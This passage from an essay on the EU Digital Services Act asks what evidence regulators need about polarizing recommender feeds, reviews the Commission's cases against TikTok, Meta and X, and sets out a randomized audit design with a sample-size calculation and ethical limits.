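Existing experiments may be more valuable. Platforms must explain to regulators, on request, how their recommender systems work and how they test them. They must also keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, these documents include data on the testing of algorithms. If a platform has already randomized a ranking change, a regulator could ask for the results, and approved researchers might be able to request the data too.

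Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the Act to study echo chambers outside the United States, particularly in countries with several parties. This would fill a gap, since most experiments on ranked feeds and attitudes have used American participants.

### Proof of causation or assessment of risk?

Under the Act, a platform must act even without proof that its feed has caused harm. Its duties cover "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, and it must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. Under the recitals, platforms should focus on systems that "may contribute" to the risks, recommender systems in particular. Even the Act's emergency powers apply to services that "significantly contribute" to a serious threat, so regulators don't have to measure each cause's share of the threat.

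A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk carelessly, even if the harm never occurs. Nor would a rise in polarization alone prove a breach, because it could happen on a platform that had assessed the risk diligently and taken sensible precautions.

Causation still matters, however, because Article 34 requires platforms to consider "whether and how" the design of their recommender systems influences each risk. Article 35 also requires effective safeguards. A company that calls a ranking change an effective safeguard against hostility is claiming that there would be more hostility without it, and a polarization score with no comparison can't support that claim.

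The Commission's most advanced case against a ranked feed concerns TikTok. In November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes these as repeated recommendations of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image, which can harm users' mental health. The same duties would apply to political polarization, although the case doesn't address it.

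Officials told reporters they had examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said they "had enough information" without the exact algorithm (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). That is plausible, because investigators can test how a feed responds to behaviour without reading its code. But officials are keeping their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence. TikTok can still contest the findings.

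*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a more basic problem with TikTok's own assessment. TikTok's main safeguard is meant to stop the feed from showing too many similar videos that are each permitted but may be harmful in a long series. To support its rating of the remaining risk as "Medium", TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules, but those removals don't show how often users still see one permitted video after another on the same theme. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them rather than by their effects.

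A platform could make the same mistake with polarization if it demoted insults to reduce hostility between parties, then cited a rise in replies across party lines as proof that this had worked.

In December 2026, the European Commission made a similar complaint about advertising, accusing Meta of failing to properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms such findings, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. It bases the fine on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so it doesn't need to work out what percentage of the harm the company caused.

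The case most relevant to polarization is still open. The European Commission began proceedings over X's recommender systems in December 2023 and extended them on 26 January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extended investigation covers whether X has assessed and reduced all systemic risks from these systems, including its switch to one based on Grok, the AI model built into the platform. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, according to the Commission's statement, which IT-Online reproduced. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on this part of the case.

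*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X, with the US government's support, is asking the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine it received under the Act. The fine was for other matters, such as blue checkmarks that regulators considered deceptive, so the case is unlikely to settle how much evidence the Commission needs about a ranked feed.

Polarization would be a harder case than these, because a platform could dispute both that its feed had an effect and that the effect was bad. The January investigation also covers Grok's role in creating and spreading manipulated images that may include sexual images of children, which nobody disputes are harmful. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what we can expect for more contested harms if regulators can't enforce the law against such images.

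The Act's lower standard of proof is reasonable for a law meant to prevent harm, since waiting for conclusive experiments could leave users exposed for years. But a finding that a platform assessed a risk inadequately shouldn't later be used as evidence that its feed polarized people, because showing that requires a comparison between feeds.

### An audit from start to finish

A platform that wanted to know whether its ranking increased hostility between voters could start by having an auditor write down exactly how the baseline feed chooses and orders posts, and which version of the ranking model it will be compared with. The platform would then either freeze the model or log every change, to avoid the uncertainty that emergency measures created in Meta's 2020 experiment. At this stage the auditor would also state the suspected harm and the smallest effect worth acting on, such as a drop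 of 1 degree in warmth towards the other party.

The platform would next begin logging each post a user saw, where it appeared in the feed and which other posts the system could have chosen. It would also log every account it suggested and whether the user followed it. These logs should begin before the experiment, so that the auditor knows what each user's feed and follow network looked like at the start. The auditor could later use them to help explain an effect, for example by finding that the ranked feed led people to follow more hostile accounts.

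Then comes randomization. Since feed ranking and account recommendation can reinforce each other, it makes sense to vary both:

| | Usual account suggestions | No account suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Baseline feed | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 gives the effect of ranking with account suggestions, and comparing groups 2 and 4 gives the effect without them. If the effects differ, the platform can't divide the result neatly between the two systems, but it can predict what would happen if it changed either or both. Some participants should be new users, whose networks the platform has not yet influenced. The auditor could assign whole communities or countries to the same feed to capture interference.

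The experiment has to be large. If people's warmth towards the other party has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 degree between two groups requires

participants per group ≈ 16 × (25 / 1)² = 10,000

Asking people the same question before the experiment makes this easier. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.8, about 3,600 participants per group are enough. Assigning whole communities would require more people.

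Platforms already divide their users in this way. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review found that the company had left a control group of about 10 percent of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show whether the changes worked.

The same case shows why such experiments need ethical limits. A 16-year-old in the control group took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the withheld changes would have saved him, but a company that has good reason to think a safeguard protects vulnerable people shouldn't withhold it to get a cleaner comparison. An audit of political hostility could reduce the risk by enrolling only consenting adults, letting them leave, and stopping early if one group is clearly doing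 worse.

The auditor would then measure several outcomes, including opinions on current issues, warmth towards each party and willingness to deal with opponents. The survey should cover everyone in the experiment, including those who stopped using the platform. With four main outcomes, testing each at the 1.25 percent level would keep the overall risk of a false positive to 5 percent or less.

A result that is not statistically significant can mean two things. Suppose the auditor decided beforehand that a drop of 1 degree in warmth would matter. If the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.3 degrees to a rise of 0.2, the data are hard to reconcile with an average drop that large. If it runs from a drop of 3 degrees to a rise of 2, the experiment was too imprecise to tell whether such a drop occurred, and the platform shouldn't present the result as reassurance.

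Finally, the auditor would follow up after the experiment ends, ideally with everyone moved to the baseline feed. Suppose people with the ranked feed finish 2 degrees colder towards the other party than people with the baseline feed. If the gap is still 1.5 degrees after three months on the baseline feed, most of the effect has outlasted the ranking. If everyone got the ranked feed instead, the gap might close because the baseline group became colder too, so its disappearance wouldn't show that the effects of ranking wear off. The follow-up would also help with the legal assessment, because the Act's recitals suggest judging a risk partly by whether its effects are irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.
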